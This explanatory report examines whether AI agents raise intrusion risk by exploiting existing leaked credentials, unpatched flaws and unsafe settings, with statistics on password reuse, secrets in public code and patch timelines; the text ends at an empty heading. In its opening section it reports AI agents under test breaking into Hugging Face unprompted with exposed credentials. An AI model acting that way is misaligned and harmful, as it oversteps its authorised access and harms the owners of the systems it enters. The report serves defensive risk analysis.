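# Leaked credentials, unpatched systems and the risk from autonomous AI agents

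## The question, the terms and the argument

A computer intrusion is any access to a computer system that its owner has not permitted. Some intruders invent a new technique, but others log in with a password that leaked in a breach elsewhere, or attack a program that its maker fixed months earlier but the victim never updated. Billions of stolen passwords, millions of exposed access keys and many unrepaired software flaws already exist, and much of what an intruder needs to use them is public.

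AI agents are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions on their own. They can search the supply of leaked credentials and unpatched systems, test what they find and combine it, all without tiring. The question is whether capable AI agents would still raise the risk of computer intrusion if nobody ever invented another hacking technique. If so, keeping AI systems from discovering new attacks will not be enough to hold the risk down, and routine maintenance such as cancelling old passwords becomes a safety measure against AI.

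In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly by using login details that other people had left exposed on the internet. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents also used previously unknown software flaws, so this incident alone doesn't show how much leaked credentials and unpatched systems contribute to the risk.

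### Credentials, flaws and settings

A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password. Access keys and tokens, which are long strings of characters that a service issues to a person or a program, are also credentials, and so is a session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. NIST's *Glossary*, from the US standards institute, reserves "credential" for the record that ties an identity to a password or device, and uses "authenticator" for the password or device itself. Most security writing uses "credential" for both. Engineers call a credential a secret when a program rather than a person uses it. A typical secret is an access key that a developer has written into program code so that the program can open a database.

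A leaked credential is one that people other than its owner can obtain, whether or not it still works, and many no longer do. NIST distinguishes secrets that help an attacker only for a limited time from long-term secrets, which let the attacker impersonate the user until somebody resets them by hand. A password is normally long-term, so it can still give an attacker access to an account long after it leaks. One protection is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password.

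An intruder with a working credential also looks much like the account's owner. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 81% of intrusions with a human operator at the keyboard involved no malicious software. This category is broader than leaked passwords, since an intruder who talks a helpdesk into resetting an account also needs no malicious software. Still, the figure suggests that attackers can do a lot with ordinary access.

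A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security rules. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cyber security terminology* (2026) includes weaknesses in how people operate a system, whereas the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Glossary* mentions only design and implementation. A badly chosen setting is therefore a vulnerability under the Australian definition but arguably not under the Canadian one. Distinguishing software flaws from unsafe settings is useful under either definition, because the maker of a program repairs its flaws, while the organisation that runs it has to change the settings.

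A patch is software that repairs a flaw, and an exploit is a program or procedure that makes use of one. A flaw that attackers use before the maker knows about it is a new flaw, often called a zero-day. Once somebody has disclosed it publicly, it is a known flaw, and a patch is usually available. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) warned in the US government's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that the risk usually rises after disclosure, because attackers become more likely to write exploits for the vulnerable software.

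They also explained why organisations may not patch at once. The patch may arrive weeks or months after the announcement. The organisation may need to test it first, or wait until it can switch the system off. If the maker has stopped supporting the product, there will be no patch. An organisation's security debt consists of the weaknesses it could know about and remove but has left in place.

Unsafe settings are part of that debt. In October 2023, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of the ten most common ones in large organisations, based on their own security assessments and their work on real incidents. The first entry is software left in its default configuration. CISA (2023) described a trend of systemic weaknesses that extends even to organisations with mature security programmes.

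The stock of weaknesses is all the leaked credentials, known flaws and unsafe settings that an attacker could still use at a given time. Its size depends on how fast people add weaknesses and how fast they remove them.

### The stages of an intrusion

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that divides an intrusion into fourteen tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Four stages are enough to follow the argument.

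- Entry: the intruder gets into the network, for instance by logging in with a leaked password.
- More privileges: the intruder turns a limited account into one with wider powers, such as changing security settings or editing the logs.
- Movement to other machines: the intruder uses the access gained on one machine to reach the next.
- Effect: the intruder copies, alters or destroys data, or stops the system from working.

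According to CISA, intruders can often enter and explore a network with a low-level account but need higher permissions to reach their objectives, and they commonly get those permissions by exploiting further weaknesses and misconfigurations inside the network. Weaknesses therefore matter at every stage of an intrusion. A leaked password for a junior employee's account may be of little use alone but very useful on a network where that account can read a file containing an administrator's key. An attack path is a sequence of such steps, each of which provides the access needed for the next.

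### What an AI agent adds to a script

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads the goal and the record of earlier steps, then picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks again. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, makes and carries out plans towards a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A language model without these capabilities takes one input and returns one output.

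Attackers used automation long before they had agents. A script repeats steps that its author fixed in advance, which is enough for some attacks. In credential stuffing, a program takes username and password pairs leaked from one service and tries them on others, in case people reused them. A worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread without human help, but a conventional worm uses only the methods its author wrote into it. When a script reaches a login page its author did not foresee, it fails and moves on to the next target. An agent can read the page, work out what has changed and try something else. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) drew the same general contrast between earlier agents, which relied on predefined rules, and agents built on language models, which can adapt to different situations without extensive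 retraining.

Agents should therefore add least where scripts already do well. Trying a billion stolen passwords on a popular website takes little intelligence. The effect of agents should show up in work that used to need a person, such as figuring out what a stray access key opens or deciding what to do when an attempt half succeeds.

### The argument in six premises

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published statement of the argument. It is mainly about what defenders should build, but it contains most of the steps. These follow in order, with support from other sources.

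1. The stock of weaknesses is large, and it lasts. A leaked password works until somebody changes it, and a known flaw stays open until somebody patches it or retires the system. Attackers do use both: *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* cites the telecoms company Verizon for the finding that credential abuse and the exploitation of vulnerabilities are leading ways in.

2. Much of the stock went unused because skilled attackers' time was scarce. On the account of Zhuo and colleagues, attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or ran generic tools against thousands. Small and unusual systems were safer than their security deserved, since tailoring an attack to each one cost more than it would bring in.

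3. Agents make that time cheap. An attacker can run many agents at once and pay for computing instead of wages. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) put the cost of exploiting a recently published flaw with GPT-4, a model from 2023, at a few dollars a time. That price is now history, but it was already below the cost of a human attacker. Nor do the agents have to be experts, because an attacker who can afford thousands of failures needs only a few successes.

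4. Agents can combine weaknesses that are minor on their own. After the Hugging Face incident OpenAI warned that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that defenders may miss when they assess each weakness separately.

5. Defenders do not remove the stock as fast as agents can use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC, found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and judged that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further by 2027.

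6. The resulting harm can be very large. Intruders who get into one system may spread to others that depend on it, including the systems that run power, water or hospitals.

Premises 1 to 5 imply more intrusions, but not how bad they would be. If criminals broke into ten times as many small firms, the result could be expensive and miserable without being a catastrophe. The argument reaches catastrophic risk only with premise 6, which has the least support in this literature. Zhuo and colleagues write of catastrophic risks and of failures that spread through infrastructure faster than people can respond. But the attacker in their model wants money from many victims and is not particularly interested in doing maximum damage to any of them. They give reasons to expect failures to spread but don't estimate how far. The NCSC is more specific about where serious harm might come from. It considered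 an increased threat to critical infrastructure highly likely, particularly where the computers that control physical equipment have weaker security.

The second premise matters more than it seems to, because it is a claim about why old passwords went unused. If attackers had no time to try them, cheap labour from AI agents will put them to use. But if the accounts held nothing worth stealing, or thieves could not turn what they stole into money, an agent that tries them all will gain little.

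Premise 5 describes a race, and defenders can run agents too. The NCSC expected AI to help the owners of systems as well as their attackers. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, so it predicted a divide between defenders who keep up and those who don't. The premise may therefore be false for a large bank and true for the small supplier whose software the bank uses. Premise 4 is the only premise the argument doesn't need, because cheap agents would still try more ways in without it. If it is true, weaknesses that a defender had reasonably given the lowest priority also start to matter.

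An agent's skill is different from its opportunity, which is what an environment makes available to an agent that has the skill to use it. The same model is more dangerous on a network with many forgotten credentials than on one with few. Opportunity can also grow without any change to the model.

### Why new flaws are a separate matter

A different claim, that AI will discover many new flaws, tends to get more attention. AI models can find some, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. But either claim could be true without the other, because leaked passwords would still open accounts if models were very bad at finding new flaws, and a model that was good at finding them would still be dangerous if every organisation cleared its security debt. Zhuo and colleagues allowed that agents may not routinely find new flaws but held that they can still carry out whole attacks faster and more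 effectively than people. OpenAI, whose agents did find new flaws, concluded that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make attackers considerably more capable. Its advice included long-established measures such as strong authentication and giving each account only the access its work requires.

The remedies differ too. Nobody can install a patch for a flaw its maker doesn't know about, so defenders can at best limit the damage. Items in the stock generally have an owner who could cancel the password, install the update, change the setting or take the machine off the network.

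The two problems are connected because a new flaw becomes a known flaw on the day somebody discloses it, and it then stays in the stock of unfixed flaws until the last user has dealt with it. As AI gets better at finding flaws, organisations have more patches to install and can fall further behind, even if the AI is used by defenders who report every flaw they find.

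## Leaked credentials and how many still work

The argument's first premise is that there is a large and lasting stock of security weaknesses. Leaked credentials have the highest published counts. These run to billions but include duplicates, passwords that stopped working years ago and accounts that hold nothing a thief would want. An AI agent can use only the credentials that remain.

### Where leaked credentials come from

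Most leaked passwords come from breached websites. Sites normally store each password as a hash, a scrambled form that software can't simply reverse, but an attacker can hash billions of likely passwords and look for matches. Thomas, Li and colleagues recovered 35.8% of the hashed passwords in their collection this way (*Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, 2017). Criminals merge the results of many breaches into long lists of usernames and passwords for credential stuffing.

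Owners can take years to change a leaked password. *A Two-Decade Retrospective Analysis of a University's Vulnerability to Attacks* (Nisenoff, Golla et al., 2023) compared breached passwords with the University of Chicago's records of every password its members had used since late 2002. When intruders breached LinkedIn in 2012, 1,415 university accounts had passwords that the researchers could later work out from the LinkedIn data. Seven and a half years passed before the owners of half those accounts had changed them.

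Malware logs come from computers infected with infostealers, programs that copy what a user types into login pages and send it to whoever controls them. Each log entry mainly contains a website address, an email address and a password, according to *Inside the Synthient Threat Data* by Troy Hunt, who runs the leak-checking service Have I Been Pwned. The thief therefore knows where to use the password, whereas a compiled list rarely records which site a row came from. Raw logs can hold much more. The 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025 used in *Tracking What Works* (2026) included details of the victim's machine, the browsing history and a list of files. Changing the password doesn't help while the malware is still running, because it can copy the new one too.

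Developers leak secrets, such as access keys, when they publish code that contains them. Many of these keys have no expiry date. Cancelling one can break every program that relies on it, so owners have a reason to leave it active even after they learn of the leak.

Attackers can also steal session tokens, such as the cookies that keep a browser logged in. These tokens usually don't last long, because they stop working when the session expires or the site ends it. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) describes how an extension can read the tokens in a browser and send them to an attacker, who can then take over the session.

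### Leaked, distinct, valid and useful

A count of "leaked credentials" may refer to leaked records, distinct credentials, credentials that still work, or credentials that open something valuable, and these numbers can differ greatly. In November 2025, a malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages that developers install and collected secrets from the machines it reached. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes the secrets stolen from 6,943 machines. There were 294,842 copies but only 33,185 distinct secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian tested them. That is nearly 80 stolen records for each distinct secret known to work. Some of the others may have worked too, because software can't automatically test a secret if nothing indicates which service it belongs to.

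Password lists also contain many duplicates. *Password reuse, credential stuffing and another billion records* (Hunt, 2017) describes two lists with a combined 1.05 billion email addresses. About 222 million addresses were on both, leaving roughly 830 million different ones. Hunt also took 10,000 addresses at random from one list and found that his service already had 76% of them from earlier breaches.

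The same cautions apply to the largest recent collection. Synthient, a threat-intelligence firm, gathered data that criminals had published in many places and gave it to Hunt so that he could notify the victims. The files held 23 billion rows. Some were malware logs, which contained 183 million distinct email addresses. The others were lists for credential stuffing. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed* reports that these lists contained 1,957,476,021 distinct email addresses and 1.3 billion distinct passwords. Some addresses are in both sets, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

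Of the 1.3 billion passwords, 625 million were new to Hunt's service, though not necessarily newly stolen. Have I Been Pwned's *Synthient Credential Stuffing Threat Data Breach* (2025) describes the lists as compilations from previous breaches. Of the addresses in the malware logs, 91% were already in the service's database and 16.4 million were new.

To find out whether the data was genuine, Hunt checked his own address and then asked some of his subscribers about the passwords listed next to theirs. He found one weak password that he had used long ago and several that he didn't recognise. Of the seven subscribers whose replies about the credential lists he described, two were still using a listed password, four recognised passwords from about a decade ago or earlier, and one may never have used the passwords listed. The malware logs seem to have been more recent, at least for one subscriber,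 who confirmed that a listed Gmail password had been correct a few months before.

These replies show that the lists contain working passwords, passwords that no longer work, and false ones. They can't be used to estimate the proportions, because the group was tiny and people who subscribe to a breach-notification service probably look after their passwords better than most. Hunt had also deliberately picked many subscribers who had never appeared in an earlier breach.

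### Secrets in public code

The numbers on secrets are better, because a company can check with the service that issued a leaked key whether it still works. GitGuardian scans the code that developers publish on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and found 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, which it reports as 34% more than in 2024. The company sells secret detection, so it benefits if the problem looks big. Its previous report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), put the 2024 total at 23.8 million, which would make the rise only about 21%. GitGuardian has since improved its filter for false alarms and recounted earlier years, lowering the 2024 total to about 21 million. The recount makes the years more comparable, so 34% is the better figure.

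AI coding tools contributed to the rise for a while. Across 2025, 3.2% of the code changes developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to about the human level. Its changes were only 0.4% of everything GitGuardian scanned that year, so they account for little of the total.

The company also publishes the share of secrets that still work, by the year it found them. If it tested all the groups in January 2026, as it did the 2022 group, and they differ only in age, the chart shows how one group would shrink over time. The last column gives the fall from the row above as a share of the secrets that were still working.

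| Year found | Average age when tested | Still valid | Lost since the previous age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about half a year | 77% | 23% |
| 2024 | about 1.5 years | 70% | 9% |
| 2023 | about 2.5 years | 66% | 6% |
| 2022 | about 3.5 years | 64% | 3% |

On this reading, owners cancel almost a quarter of working secrets within months and very few after that. Owners who respond to a leak seem to do so early, perhaps because GitGuardian emails them as soon as it finds the leak.

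The groups differ in more than age, however. At the same age, nearly 70% of the 2022 secrets still worked, compared with 66% of the 2023 secrets. GitGuardian also tested the 2022 group twice, and the share that worked fell from nearly 70% in January 2025 to just over 64% a year later. Owners had therefore cancelled about 8% of the remaining secrets in a year, compared with the 3% implied by the table. Removal slows a lot after the first few months but doesn't stop. At 8% a year, half of the remaining secrets would be cancelled in about eight years.

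The 77% presumably covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first found them, not all 28.65 million, because that is how GitGuardian calculated the 2022 share. The report doesn't give the share of all secrets in public code that worked when first found. It gives that share only for the configuration files that connect AI models to outside tools, a small part of public code, where 2,117 of 24,008 secrets (8.8%) worked. If that rate held everywhere, people would have published about 2.5 million working secrets in 2025, and 1.9 million would still have worked in January 2026. This is a rough guess, and it leaves out working secrets that nobody can test automatically.

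Independent evidence also suggests that leaked keys keep working for a long time. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites for keys exposed to every visitor. They tested keys for 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, which had been public for an average of 12 months. The share of apparent keys that worked ranged from under 0.1% for GitHub, whose keys are easy to confuse with other strings, to 85% for the messaging service Telegram. When the researchers warned the owners, half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks, but the owners had cancelled only 26% of them, so the others still worked for anyone who had already copied them.

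### How often a stolen password works elsewhere

Nobody can test two billion passwords without breaking into accounts, so estimates of how many still work depend on how often people reuse passwords. Published rates range from 1.5% to 43%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

The oldest figures on password reuse come from comparing breaches with one another. Thomas and colleagues cite a study that found 43% reuse in a sample of only 6,077 accounts. In their own sample of 22 million email addresses that appeared in more than one of seven large breaches, 17% had the same password at least twice.

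It matters more for the argument whether a leaked password still opens a particular account. Thomas and most of his colleagues worked at Google, which could compare the leaked passwords with those of its own users. The breached data covered 751 million Google users, and for 51.8 million of them (6.9%), the leaked password was also their current Google password. The figure was 24.8% for victims of phishing, in which a fake login page tricks people into typing their password. It was 11.9% for victims of keyloggers, an older kind of malware similar to infostealers, but that sample had only 1,616 users. The 6.9% probably slightly understates reuse, because Google had already forced some people to change passwords that had leaked before.

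Later figures for usernames and passwords together are of the same order or lower. Google (2019) offered a browser extension that warned people when they signed in with a username and password from a known breach. It flagged 316,000 of 21 million sign-ins, or 1.5%. People who install such an extension are probably more careful than average, yet The Next Web reported that only 26% of the warnings led to a new password. Nisenoff and colleagues found that 5.0% of current users were vulnerable when they counted only leaks that contained the person's exact university email address.

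The newest measurement is much higher. *Password reuse is rampant*, by Radwan and Zejnilovic, reported that 41% of successful human logins to sites on the free plan of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used a leaked password between September and November 2024. But the study matched only passwords, so someone who logs in with "123456" counts as compromised even if no attacker has ever seen that password next to their name. Cloudflare also counted a login as successful when the site returned the web's general "OK" code, which some sites return even when the password is wrong. The 41% is therefore evidence that people choose common passwords, but it can't replace the 6.9%.

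Success rates for credential stuffing itself are lower, because an attacker also tries people who have no account on the target site, and the site's defences block some attempts. *How successful are attacks that take advantage of password reuse* quotes a 2017 report by the company Shape Security, which typically observed success rates of 0.1% to 2%. Security Boulevard (2026) gave the same range nine years later, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb than a current measurement. Published rates can also be wrong. myNetWatchman's *The Real Economics of Credential Stuffing* describes a streaming service that saw 773 million attempts and nearly 2 million successful logins in a year, and gives the success rate as 0.0025%. The correct figure is about 0.26%, roughly a hundred times higher.

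Recent research still has to rely on the 2017 numbers. *Domijn* (2026) looked up the contact addresses for 9,000 Dutch internet domains. About 54% of the addresses had appeared in a breach, and 56% of those had been in at least one breach that exposed passwords. It multiplied these shares by Google's match rates of 7% to 25% and estimated that 2% to 8% of the domains have a leaked password that still works, but nobody has tested this estimate.

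### From a million leaked rows to opened accounts

The same kind of multiplication can show how useful a large list is to an attacker who tries it on one website. The example below starts with a million rows of usernames and passwords. Only two of its figures come from measurements, and one of those also requires an assumption.

| Step | Share kept | Left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked rows | | 1,000,000 | Starting point |
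| Distinct usernames | 57% | 568,000 | Measured: Thomas and colleagues |
| Person has an account on the site | 10% | 57,000 | **Assumed** |
| Leaked password works there | 6.9% | 3,900 | Measured at Google by Thomas and colleagues; **assumed** to hold for this site |
| Site's defences let the attacker in | 50% | 2,000 | **Assumed** |
| Account is worth having | 10% | 200 | **Assumed** |

The 57% comes from a collection of 1.9 billion rows with 1.09 billion different usernames. A short list would probably contain a smaller share of duplicates, so the million rows here are best treated as a proportional slice of a huge list.

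In the example, the attacker opens about 2,000 accounts, or 0.2% of the rows. That is within Shape's range and close to the streaming service's 0.26%, but the match is only weak evidence for the estimate, because other reasonable assumptions give very different results. The attacker would open about 40 accounts if only 1% of the people had an account on the site and its defences stopped nine attempts in ten, but about 10,600 if 30% had an account and the defences stopped one in ten. The number of accounts worth having is even less certain, because it depends on what the attacker wants.

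What a thief can do with a working password depends on the site's other defences. Google's *New research* (2017), a summary of the same study, noted that a password alone is rarely enough to get into a Google account, because the company asks for further proof when a login comes from an unfamiliar device or place. Compared with a random user, the odds of a hijacking were about 12 times as high for users whose working password had leaked in a breach and about 460 times as high for those who had given one to a phishing page. Thomas and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the extra details that phishing pages collect, such as the victim's location and device, which help the thief pass as the owner.

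An agent could in principle affect several of these steps, for example by working out where a person is likely to have an account. It can't log in with a password that has been changed, but it may be able to guess the new one.

### Old passwords, weak keys and stolen sessions

People often change a password by altering it slightly. The first person who replied to Hunt recognized two passwords on the list, an old one and one still in use. The newer one was the old one with two exclamation marks added to the end, so an attacker who had only the old password could have guessed it. Counting only the leaked passwords that still work therefore underestimates what leaks make possible, because a password that no longer works can still reveal its owner's habits.

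Nisenoff and colleagues found that 54.7% of the university passwords they guessed from leaks were identical to the leaked password, while the other 45.3% needed small changes. Guessing variations therefore raised the number of correct guesses by more than 80%. The researchers sometimes made hundreds or thousands of guesses for an account without the risk of setting off an alarm that an attacker on a live login page would face. *The 23andMe Data Breach* (2025), which analyzes a credential stuffing attack on a genetic-testing company, cites a study in which neural networks trained on similar passwords broke into 16% of the accounts tested in under 1,000 tries each. Many sites would block an attacker long before 1,000 tries.

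At the university, attackers don't seem to have used variations of leaked passwords much. Staff had seen signs of a break-in for 42.4% of the passwords that matched a leak exactly, but for only 11.3% of those that matched only after the leaked password was altered. Either attackers found the variations too much trouble or the login page blocked the extra guesses, but the records don't show which.

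A working key can also be of little use to an attacker. GitGuardian's risk model rates about 10% of working secrets as inherently low-impact, for example because they open only a test system. Demir and colleagues checked what 119 working GitHub keys could reach. The keys gave access to 9,720 code repositories in total, but some reached none and one reached 3,496, so counting them as 119 equal leaks would be misleading.

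Owners don't always know how much access their keys give. One key belonged to a developer whose software runs in the radio transmitters of drones and toys from many manufacturers. He told the researchers that it could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access. An attacker could have used it to alter the software for all those devices. Another exposed key gave complete control over several cloud services of a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. An attacker with one key like that doesn't need millions of others, and the Hugging Face incident involved only 14 exposed credentials.

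The example with the million rows doesn't apply to session tokens. A site issues a token after the user has passed every login check, including any code from a phone, so it treats anyone who presents a stolen token as having already passed those checks. Multi-factor authentication, which makes most stolen passwords much less useful, therefore gives little protection against a stolen session unless the site asks for the second proof again. Timing matters more than it does for passwords, because a thief has to use the token before it expires. The Synthient totals include only email addresses and passwords, not stolen sessions.

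## Security debt as known flaws that stay unfixed

Known software flaws make up another large part of existing security weaknesses. Organisations could fix most of them, yet many stay open for months or years. This backlog is called security debt, a term that grew out of software engineering.

### From technical debt to security debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham compared unfinished code to debt in a 1992 report on a financial program. Cutter's *Ward Cunningham* quotes the passage: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up the work if the programmers soon rewrite the code. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, by which Cunningham meant slower programming rather than break-ins. In C2 Wiki's *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalled that he needed to explain the rewriting to his boss and chose a financial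 comparison because they made financial software.

Researchers later extended the idea to security. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) defines the principal of a technical debt as the gap in value between the ideal decision and the actual one, and the interest as the extra effort needed to close that gap. *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) also counts legal and reputational damage as possible interest, and separates debt developers take on deliberately from debt they incur by oversight.

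Debts defined this way are hard to count. Veracode, which sells software testing, uses a simpler rule that counts a known flaw as debt once it has gone unfixed for more than a year. Veracode (2024) found such debt in 71% of organisations. The share was 74% in 2025 and 82% in 2026, according to Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which describes Veracode's scans of 1.6 million applications.

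Under the one-year rule, a flaw that has been open for eleven months isn't debt, even if attackers have had an exploit for ten of them. An organisation with one old flaw counts the same as one with ten thousand, so the 82% figure is a poor measure of how much debt organisations have. In 2024, when 71% of organisations had debt, only 42% of applications did. Veracode tests the code that its customers write or build into their own products, whereas most organisations mainly run other people's software and wait for the maker's patches. The broader definition, which counts any weakness the organisation could remove, has no waiting period and covers both kinds of software.

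A new flaw becomes security debt once a patch exists and the organisation has not installed it. Risks that managers have accepted are harder to classify. Suppose a hospital keeps an old X-ray machine with a known flaw because a new one is too expensive, but disconnects it from the internet. A security scan will still list the flaw as open, although the hospital has removed most of the danger. Counts of open flaws therefore overstate the debt somewhat.

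A measure of security debt based on uninstalled patches would miss flaws in products that no longer receive patches. A team may have installed every available patch and still be running devices that attackers can break into. It can clear that debt only by replacing the devices or taking them off the network.

### Where the comparison with debt fails

Fowler observes in *Technical Debt* that even ordinary technical debt doesn't behave much like a loan, and security debt is less like one still. A borrower normally repays their own loan, but an unrepaired flaw often harms strangers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives the example of old mobile-network routers at mining, energy and utility companies. Their makers no longer support them, and attackers take them over to relay attacks on other victims. The owners may never notice anything wrong. Internet scans between June and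 October 2025 found 45,000 to 50,000 unsupported wireless modems with a management page open to the public.

When suppliers leave flaws unfixed, the customers whose data they hold are also at risk. Verizon looked at weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts and found that it took almost eight months to fix half of them.

An organisation may not know that it has security debt. It can't patch a server it has lost track of, and if it never scans its systems, it has no recorded debt at all. If it starts scanning, its measured debt jumps even though its security hasn't changed. Outsiders sometimes have better information than managers do. Programmers often write notes in their code about parts they know to be weak. Quadri (2024), in *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, analysed 8,812 notes about technical debt and surveyed 222 open-source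 developers. Many developers leave security hints to help colleagues spot fragile code, but in a public project an attacker can read them too.

Unlike interest on a loan, the harm from an unfixed flaw follows no schedule. The flaw may cause no harm for ten years and then shut down the company in an afternoon, which makes it tempting to put off the repair.

### How breaches began in 2025

Verizon's 2026 study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. A breach is confirmed when someone is known to have obtained data without permission. Nearly a hundred organisations contribute cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate intrusions.

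Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, excluding breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misconduct. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19-year history. Credential abuse, the previous leader, fell from 22% to 13%. Part of that fall occurred because Verizon added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story, often over the phone, to talk someone into helping. Without the new category, credential abuse would have been at 16%.

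These percentages describe only the first step of each breach. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon compared. Tod Beardsley, who used to run a vulnerability team at CISA, pointed out in runZero's *beyond bugs* (2026) that 69% of intrusions began with something other than a software flaw, so an organisation that patched everything would still be at risk.

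Not all of the 31% comes from security debt, since the category also includes flaws that were new when attackers used them. The sample also changed, as Verizon gained contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign can use one flaw against hundreds of companies, so the bulk data may have raised the share of breaches that began with a flaw.

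According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers believe the rise is due more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers using AI. The timing supports this view, because the period studied ended before the stronger models of 2026 appeared. The phishing figures support it too. In data Anthropic gave Verizon on 793 attackers who had misused its Claude models, phishing made up 44% of the entry techniques for which they sought help, and exploiting flaws 32%. If AI had been the main cause of the shift, phishing should probably have grown too, but its share of breaches stayed at 16%.

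According to Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Verizon's evidence that slow patching leads to breaches is indirect. Its breach data and patching data are anonymous and come from different contributors, so they don't show whether the victims were the organisations that patched slowly.

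### How long known flaws stay open

CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already used. The list had 1,526 entries in February 2026. Verizon checked scans from more than 13,000 organisations for flaws on this list. In 2025, the organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They fixed another 58% on some machines but not others, and did not fix the remaining 16% at all. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

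Organisations had fixed only 26% of flaws by the end of the year, too few for the 43 days to be the time in which half of all flaws are fixed. If half of the remaining flaws were fixed every 43 days, the survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still open after t days, would be (1/2)^(t/43). That would leave 50% open after 43 days, 25% after 86 days and about 5% after 180 days. Organisations that discovered flaws at an even pace throughout the year would then have fixed about 83% of them by the end of it.

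The two figures conflict less than they appear to because they count different things. The 43-day median seems to cover only the 26% of listed flaws that organisations fully fixed. If so, they fully fixed only about 13% of the listed flaws within 43 days. The 26% is measured at the end of the year, so a flaw discovered in December counts as unfixed even if the organisation patched it a few weeks later. A flaw also counts as unfixed if the organisation missed a single copy, such as one on a forgotten laptop.

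Verizon therefore also tracked individual copies of each flaw, one per machine, using more than a billion records from the security company Qualys. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the detailed results. The last column below shows the hypothetical curve with a steady 43-day half-life.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Copies still open, year to October 2024 | Copies still open, year to October 2025 | If half closed every 43 days |
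|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 89% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 64% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 23% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 5% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Organisations at first closed copies faster than a steady half-life would predict, then much more slowly. After a year, 9% were still open. That is about 47 million copies, and roughly thirty times the share that a steady half-life would leave. The share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between day 280 and day 364. At that rate, closing half of the remaining copies would take about two more years. Leaked keys in public code show a similar pattern.

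A curve like this can arise when easy and hard repairs are mixed together. If four fifths of the copies were on machines where half of the open copies get fixed every two weeks, and the other fifth were on machines where fixing half takes 300 days, about 39% of all copies would be open after 28 days, 13% after 182 days and 9% after a year. These figures are close to what Qualys observed. Once the quick repairs are finished, almost all the remaining open copies are on the slower machines.

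The results for copies also make the 26% less surprising. Organisations had closed 91% of all copies by the end of the period. If each copy independently had a 91% chance of repair, an organisation with 14 copies of a flaw would fix all of them only about 27% of the time. Real copies aren't independent, but the example shows that an organisation can fix most copies of a flaw and still rarely fix them all. An intruder may need only one open copy that they can reach. Many of the 47 million are probably on internal machines that an outsider can't attack directly, but someone already inside the network could.

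Tenable's data look worse. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorted listed flaws by type of product and found that, for nearly every type, more than half of the affected machines were unfixed on average. Both companies could be right if most of the instances Qualys counted are in very common programs that are easy to update. Both companies sell products for managing unfixed flaws.

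Attackers use old flaws. Over twelve months, one of Verizon's partners detected exploitation of 991 flaws on CISA's list. Nearly half of these were attacked on 96% of days on average. Only a fifth of that group dated from 2024 or 2025, and organisations had had about two years to patch the rest.

Verizon modelled six years of data and found that the longer a flaw had gone unused, the less likely attackers were to use it again in the next 30 days. The probability roughly halved after 30 days without an attack, again at 90 days, and again at around nine months. Verizon linked this to the work of writing exploits and searching for targets, which limits how many flaws attackers can pursue at once, and warned that AI could remove this limit. It would then no longer be fairly safe to postpone fixing a flaw that attackers have ignored for a year.

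### Why organisations leave flaws open

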